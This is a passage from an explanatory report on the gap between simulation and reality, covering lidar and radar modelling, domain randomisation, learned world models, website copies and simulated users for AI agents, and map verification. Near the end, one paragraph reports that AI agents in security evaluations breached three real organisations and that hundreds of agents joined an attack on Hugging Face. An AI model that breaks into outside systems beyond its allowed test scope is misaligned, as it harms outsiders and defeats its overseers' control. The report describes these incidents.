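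Simulators also simplify noise. Many add normally distributed errors of a fixed size, but Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real errors depend on temperature, lighting, motion and surface, and tend to persist from one reading to the next. Persistent errors make averaging less effective. Averaging a hundred of the cart's scans reduces the noise to 0.2 cm only if their errors are independent. If the errors in any two scans have a correlation of 0.25 (an invented figure), the average still has an error of about 1 cm. A policy trained on independent noise would then rely on positions with about five times as much error as in the simulator.

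Radar is particularly prone to multiple reflections. *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) explains that radar's long wavelength makes it robust in rain, snow and fog, but also means that many more surfaces in a street are flat relative to the signal and act as mirrors. Suppose a signal travels 30 m to a car and returns by a 34 m path off a guardrail. The radar halves the total and reports an object 32 m away in the direction of the guardrail, where there may be nothing. If the simulator doesn't reproduce these ghost objects, developers can't use it to test whether the car brakes for them.

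*A Multi-Layered Approach for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Radar Perception* (Ngo, Bauer and Resch, 2021) compares three radar models with real drives on a proving ground. The first model is an ideal sensor that detects every vehicle in range without error, the second is a statistical model fitted to real measurements, and the third is a ray-tracing simulation. The researchers replayed each drive in simulation and compared the raw detections and the output of vehicle-tracking software with those from the real drive.

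For a single car driving a figure of eight, the tracking software produced vehicle outlines closest to those from real data when it used the ideal sensor. But the ideal sensor's raw detections were much less realistic, and its overall gap was the largest of the three models, so a developer who checked only the outlines would have chosen the least realistic radar model. All three models differed more from reality in scenes with several vehicles, and the researchers suggest this was probably because the models ignored multiple reflections. These were simple models from 2021, so the sizes of the gaps are mainly of historical interest.

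### Tests on matched real and simulated data

To measure the effect of a sensor model, researchers have to keep everything else the same. In an experiment cited by Huch and colleagues, detectors trained on lidar data from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, scored up to 87 per cent on simulated data. The best of them scored 19 per cent on real recordings from the KITTI dataset. The simulated streets, cars and traffic also differed from the real ones, so the sensor model was only one possible cause of the drop.

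Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift*, removed most of these differences. They took lidar recordings from driverless race cars at a competition in Las Vegas and used the cars' GPS tracks to replay the same laps in a simulator. The real and simulated datasets each had 6,000 scans of the same situations. They trained the PointRCNN detector five times on each dataset and tested it on both. They measured average precision, which combines the share of vehicles the detector finds with the share of its detections that are right. A detection counted as right if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70 per cent.

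| Training data | Tested on real scans | Tested on simulated scans |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 51.96% | 62.53% |
| Simulated | 38.23% | 96.82% |

Training on simulated scans therefore lowered performance on real ones by almost 14 percentage points. A developer could not have foreseen this drop from the figure of 96.82 per cent. Even the detector trained on real data did better in simulation, because simulated vehicles had more points and less noise.

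The loss also depended on distance. Between 33 and 67 m, the detector trained on real data and the one trained on simulated data did almost equally well on real scans, and the gap came from closer and more distant vehicles. At long range, the detector trained on real data scored only 16.31 per cent, partly because the labels contained errors. The GPS and lidar were not synchronised, and some boxes did not line up with the vehicle.

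Huch and colleagues then changed the sensor model. Adding normally distributed noise of 2 cm to the simulated distances raised the score on real scans from 38.23 to 41.61 per cent, which closed about a quarter of the gap. Removing a random 20 per cent of the points made the score slightly worse. Real lidar loses more points on distant vehicles and dark tyres, and random removal does not reproduce that pattern even when it removes the right number of points.

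A simulated lidar can be wrong even when its settings match the manufacturer's datasheet. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (Degenstein, Spengler and colleagues, 2026) compares a real 128-beam sensor with three versions of it in CARLA. The datasheet version had the right number of beams and the right 40-degree vertical field of view, but CARLA spaces the beams evenly, while the real sensor concentrates 104 of them in a band of about 10 degrees around the horizon.

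Even spacing puts the simulated beams about 0.31 degrees apart, compared with 0.1 degrees in the real sensor's central band. At 50 m, the gaps are about 27 cm and 9 cm, so about 6 simulated beams would hit a pedestrian 1.7 m tall, compared with about 19 real ones.

The researchers counted the points on a pedestrian and on a car as each moved away from the sensor. Their similarity score is 1 minus the average relative error in the number of points, with a minimum of 0. The datasheet version scored 0.213 for the pedestrian and 0.267 for the car. Entering the true angle of every beam, which required modifying CARLA's source code, raised the scores to 0.559 and 0.709. A version with only the central 104 beams scored almost the same for the pedestrian (0.558), but it had too few points at close range. Even with the correct angles, the number of points on the pedestrian was wrong by 44 per cent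 on average. Some of this error probably came from differences between the simulated and the real person, and each result comes from a single run.

The number of lidar points on a car matters only if it affects driving, so Manivasagam and colleagues, at the driverless-truck company Waabi and the University of Toronto, measured how differences between real and simulated lidar affected the planned path. They rebuilt twenty 20-second scenes from a Californian highway in simulation and ran the same driving software on both versions. They then corrected one effect at a time, using the real recording of the same scene. In the table, a detection agreement of 1 means the software detected the same vehicles in both versions, and a lower path difference means it planned more similar paths five seconds ahead.

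| Correction to the simulated lidar | Detection agreement | Path difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 3.22 |
| Removed points that did not return in reality | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| Added multiple echoes | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Corrected the distances of points | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Corrected distances and removed missing points | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Echoes made up only about 5 per cent of the input points, but adding them noticeably reduced the path difference. Removing the missing points did not help on average until the remaining points were also at the right distance. This suggests the effects interact, so a developer who tests one improvement at a time could reject one that would help when combined with others.

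Motion during the scan mattered even more than echoes. When the simulator froze both the traffic and the sensor, detection agreement was 0.49. Letting the other vehicles move during the scan raised it to 0.77 and cut the path difference from 4.57 to 3.15. Using evenly spaced beams instead of the true angles lowered agreement only from 0.77 to 0.73. Uneven beam spacing, which greatly affected the point counts in CARLA, thus had a fairly small effect on this driving software, although the sensors and roads were different.

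As with maps, an average can hide the errors that matter, because two runs can have the same overall detection score while missing different cars. One combination of corrections increased the difference between the overall scores on real and simulated data from 0.047 to 0.056, even though detection agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.83 and the planned paths became more similar.

These results show how much each effect matters, but the corrections came from the real recordings, so no simulator could apply them to an unrecorded scene. The planned paths also did not affect what happened next in the scene, so the experiment could not show whether small differences would grow over a longer drive.

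### Sensor data reconstructed from real drives

Developers can build a simulator from recordings that already contain the sensor effects, instead of writing a formula for each one. *LiDARsim* (2020), an earlier project by some of the same researchers, assembled its scenes from real drives and used machine learning to make the simulated lidar more realistic. Waabi (2023) presented UniSim, a neural simulator that runs in a closed loop, so the vehicle's actions change what its sensors receive next.

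Two techniques now dominate reconstruction. A neural radiance field is a network trained to give the colour and density at each point in a scene, so that a program can calculate the view from a new position. Gaussian splatting represents the scene as a great many small, soft-edged blobs, which a computer can draw quickly. Training adjusts either model until its images match the recorded ones.

The survey *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) lists commercial tools of this kind from NVIDIA, aiSim, Applied Intuition and Waabi, and describes a shift away from virtual worlds built by hand. It says the tools significantly reduce the gap between simulation and reality. The size of the reduction depends on where the simulated vehicle goes, because a recording contains only what the original vehicle's sensors captured. If that vehicle stayed in its lane and the simulated one swerves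 3 m to the left, the program has to draw surfaces that no camera recorded, such as the far side of a parked van. A policy that makes a small mistake leaves the recorded path, so the images are likely to be least reliable when developers want to know whether it can recover.

*Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) measures this weakness directly. It reconstructs each scene from the front camera alone, draws the view from the front-left camera, and compares what the same perception software detects in that image and in the real front-left camera's image. The paper's method, GenRe+, uses an image-generating model to improve the reconstruction. Of the methods compared, it had the smallest gap between detections on real and reconstructed images, and it produced the most realistic images when the simulated vehicle swerved. However, both cameras are on the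 same vehicle, so the test is weak evidence about views from several metres away.

Because similar detections do not guarantee similar driving, *Cam2Sim* (2026) tested a complete driving model in a closed loop. The system converts ordinary camera recordings into a CARLA scene and can show the driving model either CARLA's own images or images rendered by Gaussian splatting. The model behaved more as it had in the real reference runs with the Gaussian splatting images than with CARLA's. The scene layout was the same in both versions, which suggests that the images are a cause of the gap. However, the test covered only one urban scenario and one driving model, so it doesn't show how often better images would change a test result.

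Pedestrians are harder to reconstruct than buildings or parked cars because they change shape as they walk. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) says that reconstruction is faithful within the recorded corridor and well suited to what-if tests there, but has difficulty capturing natural pedestrian motion. OmniDreams instead generates the camera images with a video model, starting from a first frame and an abstract description of the scene. In the developers' comparison with NVIDIA's reconstruction tool NuRec, OmniDreams preserved the lanes, traffic and layout and produced more natural pedestrians.

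Reconstructed and generated data can also be used for training. *SimScale* (2025) notes that most such methods were designed for testing or for making images look better, and investigates whether simulated scenes can train a planner if they include feasible examples of how to drive. For both testing and training, generated images are harder to check than reconstructed ones. A developer can compare a reconstruction of a recorded view with the original frame, but has no original to compare with a pedestrian generated by a video model. Even if the pedestrian looks natural, the perception software might interpret it differently from a camera image of a real person in the same place.

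## Training environments that differ from the place of use

Even when a training environment has realistic sensor data, its simulated physics, starting situations and test of success can differ from those in the place where the robot will work. Software agents, in which a language model operates websites and other tools, have the same problem because developers build training environments for them too.

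### Physical sources of the reality gap

Aljalbout and colleagues match each physical source of the reality gap with the symptom it tends to cause. Their list includes the following:

| Source | Usual simplification in simulators | Symptom on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Objects touch at single points or through simple springs | Grasps slip or become unstable |
| Friction, mass and similar values | The value is wrong or never changes | The robot overshoots or stops short |
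| Motors | Torque follows the command at once | Movements are jerky, late or unstable, especially at high speed |
| Communication | Messages arrive instantly and never get lost | The robot freezes, slows down or makes jerky fallback movements |
| Battery | The voltage never drops | The motors deliver less torque than the policy needs |
| Wear and heat | Parts stay as they were when new | Performance drifts and vibrations appear |
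| Object shapes | Smooth, coarse models replace detailed ones | The robot hits parts that the simulation lacks |
| Time steps | The program calculates motion in small jumps | Small errors add up over long tasks |

Errors in simulated contact cause particular trouble in grasping and assembly. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and surfaces switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Simulators simplify these effects to run fast. *Physical AI* gives the example of MuJoCo, a physics engine that lets touching objects overlap slightly to keep its calculations smooth. This is harmless for many tasks, and it can describe a rubber fingertip better than a perfectly rigid model would. But when a robot pushes a part into a tight hole, the simulated part can slide in where the real one would jam.

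A delay has a larger effect when a robot moves faster. If the cart's brakes respond 50 milliseconds after the braking command, the cart travels another 10 cm at 2 m/s. (The cart's numbers are again invented.) A robot arm moving at 2 cm/s would travel only a millimetre in that time. One way to reduce the reality gap is therefore to run the robot slowly at first.

A robot changes during use as its battery drains, its temperature varies and its parts wear, so a simulator that matched it during training can become inaccurate. Real robots also have protective functions that simulators usually omit, such as virtual walls the robot may not cross. When one of these functions overrides the policy, the policy encounters situations that were not in its training.

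The same symptom can have several causes. A cart may overshoot because the floor is slippery, its brakes are worn or its connection is slow. *Physical AI* recommends replaying the same commands in the simulator and on the robot and comparing the responses. If the responses match, the fault probably lies in the sensor data, in situations that training did not cover, or in the test of success.

### Errors in the test of success

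Some errors are in the simulator's rule for success, such as the rule that accepted deliveries half a metre from the packing station. *Physical AI* describes a rule that accepts a part once it reaches the right depth in a hole, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. Aljalbout and colleagues add that rewards may depend on information a real robot lacks, such as the exact moment of every collision.

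More accurate physics in the simulator does not correct a rule that judges success by insertion depth. The real robot can do exactly what it did in simulation and still leave the part loose. If engineers also judge the real robot by depth, its score can match the simulated one, and the performance gap will be zero despite the error. To find the error, they would have to apply a different test, such as pulling on the part.

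Developers can check the acceptance rule by comparing a sample of accepted attempts with their physical outcomes. If the rule is wrong, they have to rewrite it and relabel the data they collected under it.

### Measuring and correcting the simulator

System identification means fitting a simulator's parameters to measurements from the real robot. Engineers record the robot's commands and responses during a set of manoeuvres, then adjust the parameters until the simulator responds to the same commands in the same way. They test the fitted simulator on other manoeuvres.

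A simulator tuned to match one manoeuvre can be wrong for others. Suppose the real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.5 and the brakes respond after 50 milliseconds. At 2 m/s the cart travels 10 cm before the brakes respond and 41 cm while braking, or 51 cm in total. An engineer who doesn't know about the delay can reproduce this distance by setting the simulated friction to 0.40, but the simulated stopping distance will then be 2.5 cm too short at 1 m/s and 7.5 cm too long at 3 m/s.

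More stops at 2 m/s would not expose the error, because friction coefficients of 0.40 with no delay, 0.50 with a 50-millisecond delay and 0.60 with an 84-millisecond delay all give a stopping distance of 51 cm at that speed. A single stop at 1 m/s would distinguish them, because the distance travelled during the delay grows with speed, while the braking distance grows with its square. *Physical AI* similarly recommends measuring motor response with fast reversals, friction with controlled pushes and inertia with loaded lifts.

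Engineers can also keep all the plausible values instead of one best fit, using Bayes' rule to combine the recordings with datasheet values and physical limits. If the recordings included only stops from 2 m/s, the result would be a range of friction and delay combinations that fit equally well, showing that the data cannot separate the two effects.

Sometimes no parameter value works because the simulator lacks a mechanism. Engineers can then train a neural network to supply what is missing. A learned actuator model predicts a motor's torque from the command and the motor's recent history. A residual model instead corrects the output of the whole simulator:

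next state = simulator's prediction + learned correction

A method called ASAP corrects a simulator by adjusting the robot's actions within it. According to *Physical AI*, ASAP's developers trained a humanoid's policy in simulation, ran it on the real robot and recorded the movements. They then trained a network to adjust each simulated action so that the simulated movement matched the recording, and continued training the policy in the corrected simulator. In tests that included a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the robot followed agile movements more accurately than with system identification, random variation of the simulator or a learned correction to its physics.

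A learned correction to a simulator can fit the recordings but model the wrong cause. If a cart's wheel sensor reports distances 2 per cent too short, for example, a network might model the error as extra friction. Tests at other speeds and loads can reveal this. A simulator fitted to one policy's movements can also be wrong in conditions those movements didn't cover, so engineers may need new recordings after retraining the policy.

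### Domain randomisation and the width of the range

Some uncertainty remains after calibration. Domain randomisation trains the policy in many simulators with different parameters, so that it does not depend on the exact values of one. The training algorithm looks for the policy settings θ that give the highest average return:

max over θ of E[ J(π_θ; ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

J(π_θ; ξ) is the expected return of the policy π_θ in a simulator with parameters ξ. The developers choose the distribution p(ξ) from which they sample these parameters, and this choice largely determines what the policy learns.

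Suppose the cart must learn how far from the packing station to start braking. It brakes as hard as the floor allows, then creeps the remaining distance at 10 cm per second. It loses the time it spends creeping, or 300 seconds if it hits the station and a worker has to clear up, and its score is minus the time lost. For simplicity, the brakes respond at once, and every friction value in the range is equally likely. Because a collision loses so much more time than creeping, the best policy starts braking just far enough away to stop on the slipperiest simulated floor.

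| Range of simulated friction | Braking starts | Result on a real floor with friction 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 to 0.62 | 35 cm away | Hits the station on every trip |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | 51 cm away | Stops 10 cm short and creeps for 1 second |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 204 cm away | Stops 163 cm short and creeps for 16 seconds |

A policy trained on the narrow range fails because that range does not include the real floor. The wide range includes it, but a policy trained on that range brakes on every trip as if the floor might be icy. *Physical AI* warns that overly broad ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures that occur in use.

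A wide range does not guarantee safety either, because the objective is an average. If the penalty for a collision were 60 seconds instead of 300, the best policy for the widest range would start braking 128 cm away and hit the station on about 7 per cent of the simulated floors. Including the true value in the range is also not enough if that value is rare. If only one simulated floor in 10,000 had a friction of 0.5 and the rest were between 0.58 and 0.62, preparing for that floor would save an average of 0.03 seconds per trip but add about 0.6 seconds of creeping, so the policy would keep braking at 35 cm.

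Developers also have to decide how often to draw new values. A floor's friction stays roughly constant during one stop, whereas sensor noise changes with every reading. If the simulator drew a new friction value between 0.10 and 0.90 every hundredth of a second, the high and low values would largely cancel. Almost every simulated stop would take around 41 cm, and the policy would never train on a floor that is slippery throughout. Related parameters should also vary together. If wet floors are both shiny and slippery in reality but the simulator varies shine and grip separately, the policy learns to ignore shine as a warning of low grip.

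Automatic domain randomisation starts with narrow ranges and widens each one once the policy performs well enough. Another approach trains the policy to estimate the current conditions from its recent experience. The cart could brake briefly early in each trip, measure how quickly it slows and choose its braking point accordingly. It would then lose little time on a floor with good grip and still stop at the station on a slippery one, provided the floor there resembles the floor where it tested the brakes.

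### Training on simulated and real data together

Co-training adds real recordings to the simulated ones and minimises a weighted sum of the errors on both:

L = w L_sim + (1 − w) L_real

The weight w prevents the larger set from dominating the smaller one. With 9,950 simulated trips and 50 real ones, an unweighted average would give the real trips 0.5% of the influence, while setting w = 0.5 gives them 50%.

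In one study covered by *Physical AI*, adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38 per cent across tasks on a robot arm and a humanoid. The benefit persisted when the real dataset grew to 400 demonstrations. In a second study, a robot pushed an object across a flat surface using only camera images. When real data were scarce, simulated data raised the success rate two- to sevenfold, but the gains levelled off unless the developers also added real data. Making the simulator's physics more accurate helped more than making its images more realistic.

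The best policies in the pushing study could distinguish simulated images from real ones, and a modest visual difference between the two helped. A later analysis suggests this is because a policy that can distinguish simulation from reality can apply what they have in common and still use the right physics for each. Making the simulator look as real as possible is therefore not always the best use of effort. However, each comparison involved a single task and modest amounts of data.

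### Results on real robots

Some well-known early successes used these methods. In 2019, OpenAI used automatic domain randomisation to train a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In ten trials, the real hand succeeded six times with cubes that needed 15 face rotations and twice with the hardest cubes, which needed 26. A conventional program chose the sequence of rotations, and the cube contained sensors. A study of walking robots from the same year combined simulation with learned actuator models. *Physical AI* reports that walking policies trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real robots without further training, but that policies for handling objects usually still need some real data.

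A policy trained only in simulation may still depend on real data. Developers may have used such data to measure friction, reconstruct the scene or choose the best of several policies. A claim that a policy transferred without real training data can therefore overstate what simulation alone made possible.

*DexSim2Real* (2026) compares ways of choosing randomisation ranges on six dexterous handling tasks. The average gap between success rates in simulation and reality was 28.5 percentage points with ordinary randomisation, 19.2 with automatic randomisation, and 8.3 with the paper's own method, in which a model that interprets images and text guides the choice of ranges. The paper's method also raised success on the real robot, so the smaller gap did not come only from lower scores in simulation.

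Other experiments varied what the simulator randomises. In *AffordSim* (2026), robots trained in simulation had to put a real banana on a plate. The banana's real position varied within a 10 cm window. The training window ranged from a fixed position to 30 cm, and each policy had ten real trials per setting. The most successful policy, Pi 0.5, achieved these results:

| Training window | Simulated demonstrations | Real success |
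|---|---|---|
| Fixed position | 300 | 10% |
| 10 cm | 300 | 30% |
| 15 cm | 675 | 40% |
| 20 cm | 1,200 | 50% |
| 30 cm | 2,700 | 40% |

The drop at the end amounts to one trial, so it is not evidence that the widest window made the policy worse. The rise from 30 to 50 per cent may not be due to the wider window, because the number of demonstrations also increased. The first two rows give the clearest comparison because they have the same number of demonstrations. Across the four policies that ever succeeded, moving from a fixed position to a 10 cm window raised the total from 2 successes in 40 trials to 7.

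*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also found that varying positions mattered more than varying appearance. Varying camera position and table height improved real-world success more than varying background, lighting and clutter, though varying all five factors together worked best. Both papers' results suggest that developers should first vary whatever changes how the robot has to move.

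AI systems can now build the simulator too. *Physical AI* describes an agent that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to turn a video of a robot's workspace into a simulated scene, then writes a program to control the robot and improves it in that scene. The agent succeeded at 10 of 18 tasks in simulation, and at 8 of those 10 on real robots. However, a simulated scene can reproduce objects accurately and still be a poor place to practise a task. In a benchmark where agents rebuild a scene and the behaviour in it from a video, GPT-6 Astra recovered object shapes more accurately than the other agents but completed only 10.7 per cent of tasks. The best agent completed 25.5 per cent, compared with 58.8 per cent for reconstructions made with human help.

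### Simulators learned from video

A video world model replaces the hand-written physics with a network trained on recordings. It generates the next camera image from the current one and the robot's action. The policy chooses its next action from the generated image, and the cycle repeats until a person or program determines whether the task succeeded. Such a model can learn how cloth folds or liquid pours without anyone writing the equations.

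The errors of a model trained on recordings depend on what those recordings contain. Most recordings show an expert completing the task, so they include few failures. *Physical AI* warns that the model will then tend to predict success whatever the robot does.

*DreamTrue* (2026) measures this effect using 240 sequences of robot actions from four policies. In the comparison model's videos, robots often completed a task after a failed grasp. On a line fitted to the results, a policy with a true success rate of 10 per cent would score about 18 per cent in the generated videos, and one with a true rate of 90 per cent would score 91. The error is largest for weak policies, which developers most need to identify. Further training cut the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points and almost removed the upward bias. However, the "true" rates came from a physics simulator, so the experiment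 shows agreement with that simulator, not a real robot.

*ProWorld* (2026) reduces false successes by adding failed attempts to the training data. These failures came from a high-fidelity physics simulation, so errors in its contact model could carry over into the learned model. The resulting scores correlated strongly with success on real robots, as did those in *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026), which reports a correlation of 0.989. Scores can correlate strongly with real success and still all be too high, and the correlation holds only for the policies that researchers compared. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the model.

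Learned simulators therefore remove the error caused by simplified formulas but introduce error through the choice of recordings. This new error can be easier to reduce, because developers can record more failures without understanding the physics behind them. In one experiment covered by *Physical AI*, researchers repeatedly ran a policy on a real robot, used the recordings to improve the world model and trained the policy further inside it. The policy did better than one trained directly on the successful attempts from the same recordings, although the world model still depended on real data.

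### Copies of websites

Software agents get most of their knowledge from text and images, but developers often train and test them on websites built for the purpose. Live sites are harder to use for this. *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark of live sites, and that 22 per cent of the tasks in another were outdated because the sites had changed. Agents training on live sites could also place real orders.

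*WebHarbor* contains copies of 153 websites. For each one, the developers listed the tasks it had to support, and coding agents built the pages, database and functions those tasks required. Human reviewers then compared each copy with the original and tried every task. This review was necessary because, in a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual defects such as images that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions such as buttons that did nothing.

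The developers compared the scores of four agents on 15 live sites and on copies of the same sites:

| Agent | Live sites | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Orchard-4B | 74.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6 | 62.8 |

The four agents rank in the same order on the copies as on the live sites, although this would happen by chance one time in 24. The gaps between their scores did change. GPT-5.1 was 10.5 points behind the larger Qwen model on live sites but 1.7 points behind on the copies. *WebHarbor* attributes the higher scores on copies to fewer blocked pages and less outdated content. If so, scores on the copies better measure how well an agent can use a website, while live scores better predict how often it will succeed for a user.

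Copies of sites can also be useful for training. The developers trained a small agent on the copies and compared it with one that had the same starting point but trained on live sites. The agent trained on copies scored 81.2 on the 15 live sites, and the other scored 74.1. None of those 15 sites had a copy in the training set. The comparison isn't exact, because the second score came from an earlier paper, the sites may have changed since, and the two agents practised different tasks. Still, the result suggests that practice on copies can transfer to live sites.

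The website copies have simpler versions of interactive maps and live tickers, and no personalised pages. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie dialogs and network delays to its generated websites because cleaner test sites leave them out. This resembles domain randomisation, and developers must likewise choose how much disturbance to add.

Some studies of transfer do not test it on live websites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) reports that agents improved steadily after training only on cloned sites. But the originals were test sites from the WebArena benchmark, which stood in for real services, so bot detection and unannounced changes may not have affected the result.

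Results on live sites can be much lower. *WebChoreArena* (2025) tested agents on tedious tasks, both on its own sites and on real ones. GPT-5 scored 48.3 per cent on the benchmark and 31.4 per cent on 70 real-world tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.8 and 24.3. GPT-4o rose slightly, from 3.4 per cent to 5.7, but 5.7 per cent is only four tasks. The two sets contained different tasks, so the drop does not measure the effect of the sites alone.

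*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live platforms. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3 per cent, far below its results on established benchmarks. More capable models have appeared since, but the reasons for failure are still informative. Bot detection and verification systems stopped many attempts, a problem that tests on copies of the platforms without bot detection could not have revealed. Six of the eight models also often reached the final confirmation step but did not submit the form.

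### Simulated users and scripted tools

Developers of customer-service agents built on language models often have a second model play the customer. In τ-bench, a widely studied test of this kind, the agent uses scripted tools to look up and change records in a small airline or shop database. A program then compares the final database with the expected result and marks the attempt as a success or a failure.

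Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and kept the same agent and 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose language models as customers, and the highest rate was 77.8 per cent. Because only the customer changed, its effect is much easier to isolate here than in comparisons between different sets of web tasks.

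The simulated customers made the job easier. They tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might ask for help with a return and wait for questions. Short messages made up 29 per cent of people's turns and 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. About 15 per cent of people's turns were polite, compared with 49 per cent of GPT-4o's. People were more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people led to lower success rates than real people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to difficulty in following the task instructions.

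Correcting one difference can worsen others. In one study, telling a simulated customer to behave more like the human participants made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The test used only 50 tasks and one prompt, so better instructions might still work.

The study also found that people and the program often disagreed about whether the agent had succeeded. People judged the agent successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33 per cent of those it had marked as successes. With a success rate of 63.6 per cent, these figures imply that the two verdicts differed in nearly half of all conversations, even though the overall success rates were similar. Neither verdict is always right. A customer can leave satisfied without knowing that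 the agent changed the wrong booking, and the program can reject a solution that its developers had not expected.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's shop tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The study also compared the simulated customers with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's scores in simulation were too low on hard tasks and too high on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct them. The simulated customers were the poorest substitute for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an agent could serve these customers worse than its scores suggest.

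Artificial settings are also meant to keep an agent's mistakes away from real systems, which works only if the setting is closed. In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The same month, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Wrongly assuming that a test is closed can harm outsiders during the test, unlike a wrong friction value, which usually causes harm only after developers put the robot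 to use.

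## Checking maps and data against the world before deployment

Two warehouses can have identical floor plans, survey reports and laser recordings, and differ only in whether a closed door at the end of an aisle opens or has a brick wall behind it. An engineer who has only these records must reach the same verdict on both buildings, so a verdict that the plan is correct will be false for one of them. Better software doesn't help, because any procedure gives the same result from the same input.

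Reading the records can expose some errors, such as a plan that gives one aisle two different widths. But a plan without contradictions may still be wrong, and checking it requires an observation that would turn out differently if the plan were wrong. To check whether a door opens, for example, someone has to try it or consult a source whose author did.

### Independent sources, origin and age

Suppose, again using invented numbers for the warehouse, that the cart's floor plan is wrong for 1 per cent of doors and the building's fire-safety drawings are wrong for 2 per cent. A door is either usable or not, so the two sources agree when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on about 3 per cent of doors and are both wrong on about 0.02 per cent. In a building with 1,000 doors, an inspector would have to try the 30 or so on which the sources disagree, and the error rate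 among the rest would be about 1 in 5,000.

If the fire-safety draughtsman copied half the entries from the floor plan, the error rate among doors on which the two sources agree is about 0.5 per cent, 25 times what it would be without copying. Copying also halves the number of doors on which the sources disagree, which makes the plan look more reliable than it is.

Developers can check street maps against satellite images. Earlier software inferred the whole road network from recent images, so its mistakes could look like changes to the roads. Bastani, He and colleagues (2021), in *Updating Street Maps using Changes Detected in Satellite Imagery*, instead compared images from different dates and updated the map only where the roads had visibly changed. This cut the error rate of map updates to a quarter. However, comparing two images shows only what changed between them, so this method can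 miss map errors that predate the first image.

An inspector has to know where each entry came from to judge whether two sources are independent, and a single entry can have several origins. According to *PGU-Decoder* (2026), companies start lane-level maps with rough data collected by many vehicles, then connect the lanes, correct their shapes and add attributes such as whether a car may cross a line. The position of a lane line and the rule about crossing it can therefore have different errors. Recording these origins also lets mapmakers find everything that came from a faulty source, as the US chart agency did after the grounding of USS Guardian.

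The age of an entry should be counted from the day somebody last observed the object, because a database may show yesterday's date when a technician has copied an old entry into a new file. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (Wijaya, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard that sorts map content by how fast it changes: vehicle positions within seconds, fallen trees within minutes, roadworks within hours, and lanes and traffic signals over days or longer. An age limit that suits lane lines is therefore far too long for roadworks. Dates and warnings also have to reach the people who use the record, and the analyst's remarks about the school in Minab apparently never reached them.

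### Survey drives

Mapping companies collect new data by sending out survey vehicles with precise satellite positioning, laser scanners, radar and cameras. According to Wijaya and colleagues, these vehicles are so expensive that companies can afford only a few, which limits the area they cover and how often they return. Ordinary cars with simpler sensors can report changes much sooner, but their measurements are less certain.

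A survey can estimate how much of a map is stale without covering all of it. If 1 per cent of a city's map were stale, a random sample of 300 locations would miss every stale entry only about 5 per cent of the time, so a surveyor who finds none can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But the sample doesn't show where any remaining stale entries are.

The surveyor also has to decide how large a difference counts as an error. People in the industry usually expect an HD map to be accurate to 10 or 20 cm, but Wijaya and colleagues knew of no official international document that required this. The survey equipment has to be more accurate than the limit the surveyor chooses.

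### How often roads changed in "Trust, but Verify"

Cars in a driverless fleet pass the same places repeatedly, so software could compare their sensor data with the map on every trip. *Trust, but Verify* (Lambert and Hays, 2021) introduced the first public dataset of real changes for testing such software. Lambert and Hays built it at Argo AI, a developer of driverless cars, using thousands of hours of recordings that its fleet had made in six US cities over more than nine months.

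Three independent panels reviewed the recordings. One identified possible changes, another confirmed them and the third described them. The team then marked the position of each changed object and counted a scene as changed if the object was close enough to the car. They included only permanent changes to lanes and pedestrian crossings because they thought a car's object detection should handle cones, barriers and temporary closures. The dataset has 1,043 recordings averaging 54 seconds, and more than 200 of them contain real changes. For the final test, the team chose recordings in which the change was unambiguous, so the results may overstate performance on subtle changes.

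Lambert and Hays also estimated how often roads change, which nobody had done before. They divided each city into tiles of 30 by 30 m and counted those where a lane or crossing changed within five months:

| City | Changed tiles per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 |
| Detroit | 5.6 |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 |
| Miami | 3.8 |
| Austin | 0.9 |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 |

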